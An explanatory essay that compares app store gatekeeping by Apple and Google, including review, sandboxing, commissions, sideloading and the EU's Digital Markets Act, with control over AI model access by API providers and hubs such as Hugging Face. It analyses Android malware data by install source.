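# AI model providers and hubs as gatekeepers, and the lessons of app store governance

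## How app stores and AI providers control access

A gatekeeper is a company whose permission others need to reach users or obtain an essential tool. The two gatekeepers in phone software are Apple and Google. They make iOS and Android, the operating systems on almost every smartphone, and since 2008 each has run the store where its users get most of their apps. Before that, mobile carriers decided what went on a phone. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Competition in the Mobile Application Ecosystem* (2023), the carriers let in few outside apps and gave security as the reason.

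A few AI companies now seem to hold a position similar to that of app store owners. As of late 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to their models but don't release them for download. Hugging Face instead runs the main site from which people download models to run on their own machines, though these models trail the best closed ones by some months.

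In the European Union, "gatekeeper" is also a legal category. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules of conduct for large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. These rules have applied since March 2024.

### How an app reaches a phone

An iPhone developer joins Apple's programme for $99 a year. Apple checks the identity of the person or business, then issues a certificate, a digital credential for signing apps. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, the phone runs only code signed with an Apple-issued certificate. An app without that signature won't start, and the user can't override the block. Even a firm that writes an app only for its own staff needs Apple, because the phone must get confirmation from Apple the first time the app opens.

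App review is the check a store makes before it lists an app or an update. *Entry and competition in mobile app stores*, by the economist Scott Morton, described the process in early 2024. Reviewers check whether the app works as advertised, contains illegal or objectionable material, and follows the store's privacy and security rules. Apple had about 500 people reviewing some 100,000 apps a week, or roughly forty per reviewer per working day, while Google relied more on automation. Apple has since added AI tools that compare apps with each other and flag suspicious changes in updates, with human reviewers taking the harder cases, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026).

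Review turns away a lot. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives 9.1 million submissions for the year and 2.09 million rejections, or 23 percent. Most of the rejected submissions broke the rules on performance, the section that deals with bugs, missing content and misleading descriptions. About 151,000 broke the rules on safety. (One submission can fail on several grounds, and developers fix and resubmit: Apple later approved 387,000 of the rejected ones.)

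Once an app passes, Apple lists it and takes a commission on digital goods that people use on the phone, such as a game's extra levels or a music subscription, but not on things like plane tickets. Apple (2020) set out the rates that most of the later argument concerns, which are 30 percent as standard and 15 percent for developers who earn up to $1 million a year. Rates now vary by region. Apple cut the standard rate in China to 25 percent in March 2026, AppleInsider reported, and in the EU the rate on in-app purchases fell to 26 percent on 1 October, according to The Next Web's *Apple overhauls EU App Store fees to settle its DMA dispute* (2026). In the US, the UK and the European Economic Area, Google has since June 2026 charged 20 percent on most purchases by users who installed the app after the change and 25 percent on most by those who already had it. It charges 10 percent on subscriptions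 and on a developer's first $1 million of yearly earnings. Google adds 5 points if the payment runs through its own billing system.

App updates also go through review, and Apple rejected roughly 800,000 of them in 2025. Almost all approved updates install automatically. Apple counts 46.6 billion automatic updates and 0.7 billion manual ones in an average week, so whoever can delay an update can delay it for nearly all of a developer's customers at once.

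The last step is removal. Apple took down 166,899 apps in 2025, about 91,000 of them for fraud and 72,000 in a clear-out of outdated software. Developers filed 26,305 appeals against removals, and Apple restored 423 apps. Apple says it restored so few because most apps under appeal were illegal or fraudulent. That may well be right, but the number would also be low if appeal reviewers rarely reversed decisions.

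Android has always been less restrictive. Developers sign apps with keys they make themselves, and users can install apps from several places. One is Samsung's Galaxy Store, which comes on Samsung phones. It is an alternative app marketplace, meaning an app store run by someone other than the maker of the phone's operating system. Users can also sideload apps, which means installing them from outside the official store, typically by downloading them from a website and clicking through a series of warnings. But the Department of Commerce put Google Play's share of Android downloads above 90 percent.

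Google is now tightening its rules for installing Android apps. Since 30 September 2026, developers whose apps reach users in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand through seven big stores, including Google Play and Galaxy Store, have had to prove their identity to Google and register their apps. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reported that the rule goes worldwide from January 2027 and then expands over some months to every source of apps, including websites. Google checks who the developer is, not what the app does. Users will still be able to install unregistered apps, but with more trouble. Forsythe (2026), the Google manager in charge, described two ways in the announcement *Android developer verification*: a developer tool that installs apps from a connected computer, and an "advanced flow" with checkpoints against scammers who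 talk their victims through an installation. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, added that users face a 24-hour wait. But Google (2026) has also promised a simpler installation process for outside stores that meet its safety criteria.

The iPhone had no approved store besides Apple's own until the EU's Digital Markets Act required Apple to allow others there. Since 2024, companies such as the games maker Epic have run their own marketplaces on iPhones in the EU. Apple still checks the apps they carry through a process it calls notarisation, which covers malware and basic integrity but leaves out most of the App Store's rules on content and business. It also charges a 5 percent commission on digital sales in apps from outside the App Store (Apple, 2026). In December 2025, Apple allowed other marketplaces on iPhones in Japan to comply with a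 Japanese law. It still blocks apps from sources it hasn't approved, and SecurityWeek reported Apple's count of 2.9 million blocked attempts to install or launch such apps in a single month.

The DMA also has an interoperability mandate, which requires a platform to let rivals' products work with its functions on equal terms. This might mean that another company's headphones can pair with an iPhone as easily as Apple's own.

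### Review and the sandbox

App stores review an app before releasing it. The operating system, not the store, enforces the sandbox, which restricts the app while it runs.

On an iPhone, each app has its own storage area, can't read other apps' files, and can reach anything outside that area only through services that iOS provides. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* also describes entitlements, which are permissions for particular features. They are part of the app's signature, so nobody can change them afterwards. Android gets a similar result by treating each app as a separate user of a shared computer. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then stops one app from opening another's files. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* says that an attacker generally has to break the kernel to escape the sandbox on a properly configured phone,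 but that no single protection is invulnerable.

If a torch app tries to copy data from your banking app, the sandbox blocks it, even if a reviewer missed the malicious code. But if the torch app shows a fake copy of the bank's login page and you type in your password, the sandbox doesn't stop it, because the app has used only its own screen and storage. A reviewer might have caught the fake page.

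An app sideloaded on Android runs in the same sandbox as one from Google Play, so letting people install apps from elsewhere weakens review but not the sandbox. Because iPhones have both protections, a low rate of malware on them doesn't by itself show that App Store review works. The Department of Commerce noted that people disagreed about how much of the protection came from vetting and how much from the operating system. The two also overlap, because reviewers help enforce the sandbox's limits by rejecting apps that call hidden operating system functions to collect private data.

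### How a model reaches a user

Businesses most commonly reach AI models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. A developer opens an account, accepts the terms and receives a key, a secret string that identifies the account. The developer's software sends text with the key, the provider runs the model and returns an answer, and the bill depends on the amount of text sent and returned. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) credits OpenAI's GPT models with helping to make this arrangement normal. API access has no close equivalent of app review. Providers do little checking before granting access and more while the customer is using the service, which they can do because every request passes through their computers.

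Customers can also buy access to the same models through a cloud company. Amazon, for instance, resells Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service, alongside models from other developers. The customer then uses an Amazon account and pays Amazon, and both companies' terms apply.

Some people use a model through an assistant built into their phone, without going to the model's maker. In December 2024, Apple enabled Siri to pass questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT, so Apple, itself a gatekeeper, decides which other gatekeepers' models people can use through Siri.

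Downloading a model differs from other routes of access because whoever has the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, can run and alter it. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Open source in the strict sense also requires information about the training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with available training data fell from 79 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

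Longpre and colleagues took their data from Hugging Face, where four of the nine authors work. It is the largest model hub, a site that hosts and distributes models uploaded by others, and it held more than two million of them in November 2025. That total somewhat overstates the hub's size, because many models are rarely downloaded. When the researchers excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, about 851,000 remained, and these accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads.

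Users often download a repackaged copy of a model instead of the original file. Volunteers and small companies compress popular models to fit on ordinary computers and upload them under their own names. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 percent of the downloads of models less than a year old between August 2024 and August 2025, ahead of the model developer DeepSeek, which had 9.6 percent. App stores have no close legal equivalent to these repackagers.

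### The five levers

App stores and AI providers can both control access through admission, price, ranking or default placement, quality of service, and removal.

The most obvious form of control is deciding what and whom to admit. Apple's rules long banned stores within its store, and Meta complained to the Department of Commerce that Apple had stretched the ban to cover Instant Games, a feature for playing small games inside a Meta app. AI providers more often use tiered access, giving customers different models or limits according to who they are. When OpenAI released its o1-preview model in September 2024, only developers in its highest spending tier could call it through the API at first.

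Powerful customers can pay much less than the advertised rate. Google Play's was 30 percent, but evidence in the court case between Epic and Google showed that Spotify had negotiated 4 percent. Model prices have mostly fallen so far, as when OpenAI offered GPT-4 Turbo as a cheaper and better GPT-4. But the provider alone sets the price, and a company that has built its product on the model learns what it will pay when the provider announces it.

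Defaults matter because most people don't change them. Apple Music comes preinstalled on the iPhone and Spotify doesn't, which Spotify says makes users less interested in looking for alternatives. Apple replied that Spotify had twice as many paying subscribers in 2019. Apple used the same kind of control over access to AI when it linked Siri to ChatGPT.

Quality of service is harder for an outsider to see. Apple reserves some of the iPhone's functions for its own apps, so a rival can be in the store, pay the normal rate and still have a worse product. OpenAI put a fast model and a slower, more thorough one behind the single name GPT-5, and software called a router chooses between them based on its estimate of how hard each question is. Two people using GPT-5 may therefore get different amounts of computing for their money.

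The last means of control is removal, which governments sometimes require. In 2025 Apple withdrew 39 apps belonging to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from its American store to comply with a US law, and restored them on 13 February after an executive order. AI providers can also cut off a customer entirely. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken the terms of service. Hubs have less control, because deleting a model from Hugging Face doesn't affect copies people have already made.

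Control over access worries people most when the gatekeeper also competes with the customer. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, has bought access to Claude while Anthropic sold its own coding tool, Claude Code. If a supplier raised the price or slowed the service to weaken such a rival, economists would call it foreclosure. Cursor's protection is that it also offers models from OpenAI and Google. Using several competing providers at once, known as multi-homing, makes it easy to leave any one of them. Scott Morton points out that phone owners rarely have that option because they typically carry one handset. A developer who wants to reach an iPhone owner therefore has to deal with Apple.

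## The main views on who should control access

Since the App Store opened, people have argued about whether Apple should be its gatekeeper. The debate about AI models is newer but involves several of the same companies. Most arguments take one of four views: that a single controlled point of access protects people, that the law should open up access, that safety checks should be kept but separated from sales, or that competition will solve the problem.

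People and companies can combine these views. OpenAI keeps its strongest models on its own computers but has also signed an open letter defending models that anyone can download. Someone could reasonably want tight control over phone apps and an open market in AI, or the reverse.

### One controlled entrance protects people

Apple's *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* (2021), published while critics were pressing the company to allow sideloading, makes the fullest case for company control over which apps run on phones. It starts from the PCs of the time when Apple designed the iPhone, which were full of viruses that people could catch by downloading a program or just visiting a website. A phone would hold more private information, and many more people would carry one. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, wrote in 2007 that the company was trying to do "two diametrically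 opposed things at once", which were to give developers an open platform and to keep malware off the phone. Apple decided to review every app itself.

A single store also helps when a malicious app gets past the reviewers. Apple can remove the app and block later versions. Apple argued that if there were other stores, the app would move to one with weaker checks.

One reply is that sideloading is optional, and people who want to take the risk should be free to. Apple answered that other people would get hurt too. An employer or a school might require an app that's available only outside the App Store. Criminals could build a convincing copy of the store and trick people into using it. A second way to install apps would also give criminals more reason to attack iPhones in general. If that last step is right, sideloading isn't a purely private choice, because the people who choose it raise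 the risk for everyone else.

Apple also enforces privacy rules through the store. It warned that apps from outside it wouldn't have to carry its privacy labels, which tell users what data an app collects, and that big advertising companies might leave the store to escape such rules.

In September 2025 Apple made similar arguments against the DMA. In *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025), it objected that other companies were using the law to request the full content of people's notifications and the history of Wi-Fi networks they had joined, which could reveal a visit to a fertility clinic. It also argued that making iPhones work more like Android phones leaves less choice for people who prefer a locked phone. In its formal submission that month, Apple (2025) asked the EU to repeal the DMA or, failing that, to have an agency independent of the European Commission enforce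 it.

AI developers reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. The maker of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything people will do with it, so it cares more about being able to step in after they start using it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering its new language model, GPT-3, through an API instead of releasing it. The API would bring in revenue, it would let smaller organisations use a model that few of them could afford to run, and it would make misuse easier to control. OpenAI could widen access gradually and cut off harmful applications, but it could not recall a model it had released. At that stage it also reviewed every customer's application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. This was much closer to app review than what most API customers go through now.

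Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this practice and set out a theory of it. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Holding back part of the file works badly, because users end up knowing either too little to run the model or enough to do whatever they like with it. Once the file is released, the developer can't take it back or stop people passing it on. Shevlane proposed that the developer keep the file and let people use the model under set conditions, much as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms of a building. The developer then decides who may do what, watches for violations and withdraws any capability that proves dangerous. It must also stop users retraining or copying the model, since anyone who can do that can remove the restrictions.

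Developers who release a model's weights give up control over access to it, which worries Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he wrote that open weights are very hard to guard or monitor and cannot be withdrawn after release. He doubts that giving defenders the same model, a common reply to this concern, always offsets the risk. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models, and pointed out that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running their own copies.

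Providers also use tiered access for safety. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to organisations it had vetted, because its safeguards weren't yet good enough to stop people using a wider release for cyberattacks (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI lets security workers who prove their identity use models that refuse fewer requests (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It said it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria, though it still writes those criteria itself.

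The case for one controlled entrance needs four premises:

- 1a. Reviewers catch harmful apps that users couldn't recognise for themselves.
- 1b. A second, laxer entrance endangers even people who never use it.
- 1c. An AI provider can spot misuse and stop it only while the model stays on its own computers.
- 1d. The gatekeeper uses its control mainly to protect people, or someone else can make it do so.

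Apple and OpenAI say little in these documents about the gatekeeper's motives. Shevlane accepted that developers who sell AI services might make poor decisions about access without being accountable for them. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules instead, as governments do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. He also denied that giving everyone the model would share out power, because each person would be free to use it but would have no say in how others did. That seems true, but a business with its own copy does escape one kind of power, the provider's ability to cut it off.

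### The law should open the entrance

Thirteen companies and trade groups founded the Coalition for App Fairness in September 2020, including Spotify, Match Group and Epic Games, which has fought both Apple and Google in court. "One company has total control over the iOS ecosystem," the Coalition for App Fairness (2020) complained. It accused Apple of writing restrictive policies that bind competitors but not its own apps, forcing developers to use its payment system, and stealing developers' ideas.

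The Coalition for App Fairness says app stores can be beneficial when their owners run them fairly, and it doesn't want to abolish them. The first principle in its *Our vision for the future* is that no developer should have to use one store exclusively. A store that developers could leave would have to compete for them on price and treatment. Microsoft adopted ten principles for Windows 10 that built on the Coalition's and included a promise not to block competing stores. Microsoft gave up less by making this promise than Apple would have, because people had long been used to installing Windows programs from anywhere.

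The technology analyst Evans is sceptical of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), but *Remaking the app store* explains why the EU wrote a law when developers could already sue. Regulators and courts often take longer to decide a case than a technology platform stays important, so the EU wrote broad rules in advance. It tried to redesign the system so that Apple would no longer have the control to abuse, instead of banning abuses one at a time. The law therefore lets in other app stores in case Apple uses its own to keep apps out, and other payment companies in case Apple uses its payment rules against rivals.

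The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, has also declined to let Apple decide what security requires. Apple complains that the Commission rejected its proposals for changing some features and hasn't accepted privacy and security concerns as valid reasons to refuse a rival's request. But a gatekeeper's security concerns often align with its commercial interests, and outsiders have trouble telling them apart, so a general right to refuse on security grounds could leave the rule with little effect. Two days after Apple's attack on the law, Europe's consumer groups defended it in BEUC's *The Digital Markets Act is good for European consumers* (2025), calling it a fundamental tool to "rebalance market asymmetries".

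*Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), argues that a few companies already control important layers of the AI supply chain, which can chill investment, hold back innovation, harm users and threaten national security. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, traced that concentration to the technology itself. If it comes from the way people build AI rather than from a few companies' temporary lead, it will probably last, and there is a case for treating models as infrastructure, like a railway or a telephone network whose owner has to serve everyone on fair terms. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and governing AI in the public interest* makes the wider political argument that power concentrated in six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, risks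 widespread surveillance and manipulation.

In July 2026 many AI companies took the same side in the dispute over open-weight models. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. An open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argued against restricting such models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and Hugging Face signed, and OpenAI did so a little late, but Anthropic didn't. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had put OpenAI on the other side.

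The signatories argued that open weights let a small company or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They said open weights also create rivals to the leading developers and let customers keep their data and know-how under their own control. On safety, their argument was the reverse of Amodei's. Intruders can breach closed models, and closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, so relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of comparable strength. The signatories admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they didn't think a ban was the right response.

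According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter on X and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty". Huang and others on the list have an interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers with such chips. Closed-model companies also have an interest, since they stand to gain from extra scrutiny of open models. Axios reported that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety end up protecting the largest companies. Anthropic denied ever wanting a ban. Amodei wrote that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition and do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

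The letter only partly supports the case for opening access. It asks the government to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, widen access to computing power and leave open models alone. It doesn't ask for a rule requiring anyone to open a closed model or sell access to a competitor, so Google and OpenAI could sign it without changing how they treat their customers. Narechania and Sitaraman's approach would require much more of them.

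People who want the law to open the entrance rely on these premises:

- 2a. Developers and users have no realistic way round the gatekeeper.
- 2b. The gatekeeper uses that position to raise its own profits and hold back rivals.
- 2c. Other protections can make up for most of the safety lost when the entrance opens.
- 2d. Regulators can write rules that open the entrance in practice, even when the gatekeeper resists.

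### Keep the check, separate it from the selling

John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, thought both sides were confusing app stores with security measures. He pointed out in *Tending the Garden* (2020) that an app store can exist without any security measures, and most of the security measures can exist without an app store. What people think of as App Store security is a bundle that includes code-signing, the sandbox and limits on which of the phone's functions outside developers can use. It also includes a separate rule that every app must come from one store, which is the main part that lets Apple reject a business model or take a share of the revenue.

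Bergmayer would end the exclusivity and keep the rest. Users could install apps from anywhere, but the phone would run only code signed by a known developer. The phone's maker wouldn't have to own the signing system. When Public Knowledge published the proposal, it explained that several organisations could issue certificates, as several already do for encrypted websites. A small company selling a budgeting app from its own site, for example, would prove its identity to one of these organisations, receive a certificate, sign the app and put it up for download. The phone would check the signature and run the app in the sandbox. If the app turned out to steal passwords, the issuer could revoke the certificate, and installed copies would stop opening.

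That example keeps most of the protection, but nobody reviews the app before people install it. A fake bank login page could get through, and the fear of being identified would have to deter developers from doing what reviewers now catch. Bergmayer also recognised that certificates are themselves a form of control. Whoever issues them can shut down software that people already have, and a government can order an issuer to do so. Having several issuers limits commercial control more than political control.

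Bergmayer thought app stores had probably done more good than harm. On PCs, he noted, many game makers choose to sell through Steam, a store that takes 30 percent, because customers like buying there even when they have alternatives. He wanted duties only for dominant platforms, and suggested judging dominance by the cost of exclusion, meaning what a business loses if the platform shuts it out. He based those duties on a principle in American law, from an 1876 Supreme Court case, that owners who put their property to a use the public depends on must accept some public control over it. The duties include letting users change default apps, opening major new features to outside developers sooner, and giving developers a fair process when a store turns them down. He admitted that platform owners would need extra staff and might release features later.

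Evans would change less. He thinks the locked phone is the right trade-off for almost everyone, but also that Apple has used the lock for its own ends. Apple refuses apps full access to the phone's files entirely for security. It had serious security and business reasons for keeping other companies' payment apps away from the iPhone's contactless chip. Its ban on game-streaming services, he wrote, had no security reasoning behind it. He suggested that the EU might have done better to go after self-preferencing, which is when a platform favours its own products, and leave the design of the phone alone. That would be difficult in mixed cases like the contactless chip, where a regulator would have to decide whether security or business was the real reason. Bergmayer's plan needs fewer such judgements because it removes the exclusive store.

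Google's new identity check for Android developers does part of what Bergmayer wanted, since it separates identity from content. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, wrote that the check would make it much harder for criminals to quickly release another harmful app after Google removes the first. But Google alone does the checking, so every developer who wants an app to install normally will have to satisfy a company whose own apps may compete with theirs.

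The closest thing AI has to a separate safety check is testing by someone other than the seller. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with smaller ones exempt. Amodei wrote that these tests, rather than prior assumptions, should determine whether open models are more dangerous. Shevlane suggested something more ambitious, a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities. Either plan would reduce the influence of a provider's commercial interest on safety decisions. Revoking a certificate can stop an app from running, but nothing similar works on a model once people have downloaded its weights, so a test before release would have to be right the first time.

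This position has three premises:

- 3a. The protections that matter most on a phone work just as well without an exclusive store.
- 3b. Someone other than the seller can run the remaining checks competently.
- 3c. Dominant gatekeepers won't give up commercial control unless someone makes them.

### Competition is enough

On phones, this view is that people who dislike the iPhone can buy something else. Evans makes this argument about the small number of technical people who want to be able to change anything on their device. He also mentions theories of competition law under which Apple is far from a monopoly and so can simply answer Spotify's complaints with "tough". Apple complained that the DMA singles it out even though Samsung leads the European smartphone market.

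Bergmayer had already given the best reply. People who switch phones have to buy a new device and lose the apps they've paid for and services like iMessage. Developers can't switch at all, because they have to follow their users.

But a company that builds on an AI model chooses the model itself, and its customers may not know or care which one it uses. It can switch providers quickly or, like Cursor, use several at once, without its users having to do anything. This difference from phones is the strongest point in the argument for leaving AI alone. A provider that raised prices or let its service get worse would risk losing the business quickly, and that risk may deter it from trying.

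Open-weight models strengthen the argument, because nobody can take away a copy that a customer has already downloaded. The leading companies' advantage may also be short-lived. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to match its restricted Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If so, a customer refused the best model would wait some months for an equivalent. Most businesses could tolerate that, though perhaps not a hospital trying to fix its software before attackers have an equally good model.

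The signatories of the open-weights letter come close to this view when they say that open models keep customers from being locked in to one provider. OpenAI told the US government in 2024 that progress "relies on innovation and free market competition". Neither rejects all rules. The signatories want public money for computing power and shared tools, and OpenAI thought developers of the most expensive models should assess them for catastrophic risks.

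Changing provider may also be harder than changing the address to which a program sends its text. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using a two-period mathematical model of the market. In the first period, a business adapts an established developer's AI model for its own product. As people use the product, the business learns that AI model's strengths and failures, and adapting it gets cheaper. In the second period, a competitor offers another AI model. Only some of what the business has learned carries over, so switching means paying to learn again. For example, the makers of a coding assistant can see which suggestions programmers accept and tune the product accordingly, but much of that tuning may suit only the AI model that made the suggestions.

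Xu and colleagues' results also give people who oppose new rules an argument. If this kind of learning is strong enough, the established developer charges a low fee at first, because a business that has built up experience will probably stay and pay later. If a law requires that developer to publish everything that would help customers adapt its model, much of that information would also help them adapt a competitor's model. The developer can no longer expect to keep the business, so it has no reason to offer the discount and raises its fee immediately. The business may then invest less in its product than it would have without the law. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss is bigger than the later gain from easier switching. Outside those conditions, the law does no harm and can help. The trap can also disappear if experience carries over well from one AI model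 to another. The results don't establish how often an openness rule would backfire.

The case for leaving things to competition depends on three premises:

- 4a. Customers can move from one AI model to another quickly and cheaply.
- 4b. There will go on being several good models to choose from, including some that people can download.
- 4c. Rules that force access open would do more harm than the gatekeepers do.

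### Four questions that divide them

Apple's case depends on app review and having only one store providing much of a phone's safety. If most of that safety comes from the sandbox and code-signing, Bergmayer's plan gives up little and sideloading is less worrying. Settling this takes evidence that separates the effect of review from that of the operating system.

People also disagree about how much the gatekeeper's control harms developers and users. High commissions clearly matter to the companies that pay them, but it's less obvious that they leave the public with worse or more expensive apps. Beyond music, ebooks and a few others, Evans struggles to name any kind of business that works on Android but that iPhone owners can't have. If the harm is small, there isn't much to fix by any method, so people who want the law to step in should be able to name more such businesses, or show that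 the control raises prices or stops products from being built.

Even if the problem is large, people disagree about whether a law can fix it. Evans imagines the EU telling Apple to let apps use another payment company, and Apple agreeing but charging 27 percent instead of 30. He thinks the law is partly to blame, because it tells Apple both to give up control and to keep using it to protect people. Defenders of the DMA can reply that a company's first attempt to comply with a law is rarely its last. Bergmayer's position depends almost as heavily as the Coalition's on mandates working, since he doesn't expect platform owners to change enough by themselves.

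Finally, AI models may differ from apps in how easily users can switch and in who gets hurt. A malicious app mostly harms the person who installs it, so many people find it reasonable to let users accept the risk. When someone uses a model to write malware or design a virus, the victims are other people who never accepted that risk. Apple had to argue that sideloading endangers bystanders, but few dispute that AI misuse does. People disagree about how much a given model adds to what attackers can already do, and whether keeping it behind an API would stop them.

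## Do app review and limits on sideloading make phones safer?

Android makes it possible to separate the effect of app review from that of the operating system. Apps from Google Play, other stores and websites all run in the same sandbox, so the sandbox can't explain differences in safety between them. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) compared these sources on 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019.

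### Where unwanted apps come from

The devices belonged to people who used a security company's antivirus app and had agreed to share data. The app regularly queried the company's servers about each app on the phone, sending a fingerprint of its file, the key its developer had signed it with and, if Android had a record of it, the name of the program that installed it. The installer's name showed where the app came from, such as Galaxy Store if Samsung's store app had installed it or a website if Chrome had.

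But a malicious installer can use the same name as a legitimate one, so the researchers searched each phone's records for the installer and took its fingerprint and signing key from the query closest in time. This worked for 413 million of the 1.7 billion installs, or 24 percent. They then sorted the installers by hand into types such as stores, browsers and backup tools.

The researchers called a file unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many engines at once. The label covers malware, such as programs that steal banking passwords, and nuisances like aggressive advertising, which made up 60 percent of the unwanted files. The researchers had VirusTotal reports for only 13 percent of all files and counted the rest as harmless, so the true rates are probably higher. Some flagged files may be harmless, though, because the second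 most common family was a tool for disguising an app's code, which honest developers also use.

By this test, 18 percent of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app in four months. The last column of the table shows each source's share of unwanted installs divided by its share of all installs, relative to the same ratio for Google Play.

| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Files that were unwanted | Risk per install (Google Play = 1) |
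|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Alternative markets | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Files the user opened by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | about 19 |
| Manufacturers' and carriers' own software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | about 19 |
| Backups and transfers from an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% | too few installs to tell |

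Most apps come from Google Play, so it was by far the biggest source of unwanted apps, even though its apps were among the least likely to be unwanted. Kotzias and colleagues conclude that its defences work but that many unwanted apps still get past them. Necro, the most widespread malware family, was found on 680,000 devices. One app known to have carried it was CamScanner, a popular document scanner on Google Play. Its developers blamed another company's advertising code.

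The researchers also say that alternative markets are five times as risky as Google Play, while the table's last column says 2.4. Both are right, but they have different denominators. The five comes from dividing 3.2 percent by 0.6 percent, and those rates count files. A file counts once whether one person installed it or a million did. The 2.4 counts installs. (The paper's own total confirms this. If the rates counted installs, weighting them by each source's share of installs would give the overall rate, which works out at about 0.75 percent. The paper gives 1.6.)

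Suppose a store carries 100 apps, three of them bad. If each good app has 1,000 installs and each bad one has 100, then 3 percent of the apps are bad but they account for only about 0.3 percent of installs. Alternative markets seem to have followed this pattern, since unwanted apps there were less popular relative to other apps than they were on Google Play. The share of apps that are bad is a better guide to how well a store screens submissions, but the share of installs matters more to someone about to install an app.

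When the researchers repeated the analysis on all 1.7 billion installs, which may have included a few impostors, they found alternative markets 6.5 times as risky per file. The same calculation gives 3.6 times per install.

By contrast, files opened by hand look four times as risky as Google Play per file but about 19 times as risky per install (14 on the full data), so the unwanted ones must have been popular. Opening a file by hand is sideloading in the ordinary sense, though the records don't show where the file came from. The researchers suggest that some people knowingly install such apps because they want what the apps do.

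The rate of bad apps per file also varies widely among alternative markets. It was 0.7 percent for Amazon's store, 0.9 percent for the phone maker Vivo's and 1.2 percent for Samsung's, all fairly close to Google Play's. The Iranian store Bazaar had a rate of 10.5 percent and Huawei's store 11.7 percent, about 19 times Google Play's. So a store can keep most bad apps out without being the only one on a phone or belonging to the maker of the operating system, but many stores don't.

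The stores explain only part of the difference, because people choose where to get their apps, and someone who goes looking for a pirated game may be less careful generally. The sample also covers only phones with antivirus software and includes relatively few from China, where alternative stores are popular.

### Google's ratios

Google's numbers make sideloading look much worse, and the older ones at least include the underlying rates. Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019) reported "potentially harmful applications", which include trojans, spyware and phishing apps, on 0.08 percent of devices that used only Google Play and 0.68 percent of devices that also installed apps from elsewhere, a ratio of about eight. Per install, the rates were 0.04 percent and 0.92 percent, a ratio of 23.

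The year before, the ratio per install was 74. Sideloaded apps were less often harmful in 2018, but Google also began counting click fraud, in which an app fakes clicks on advertisements, as harmful. That change doubled Google Play's rate and so roughly halved the ratio, without affecting any phone's safety. Google also stopped counting risky apps that people install deliberately, such as tools for removing Android's restrictions.

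By comparison, in the data from Kotzias and colleagues, installs from outside Google Play were only about three times as risky as installs from Google Play. I suspect the ratio is this low largely because their definition includes nuisance advertising, which many Google Play apps contain.

The newer figures come without the calculations behind them. In August 2025 Frey wrote that Google had found "over 50 times more malware from internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. By March 2026 Forsythe put the figure at over 90 times, but for "sideloaded sources" rather than "internet-sideloaded sources". Neither gives the period, defines malware, or says whether the comparison counts apps, installs or phones. The rise from 50 to 90 could mean that sideloading got more dangerous, Google Play got cleaner, or Google measured something else.

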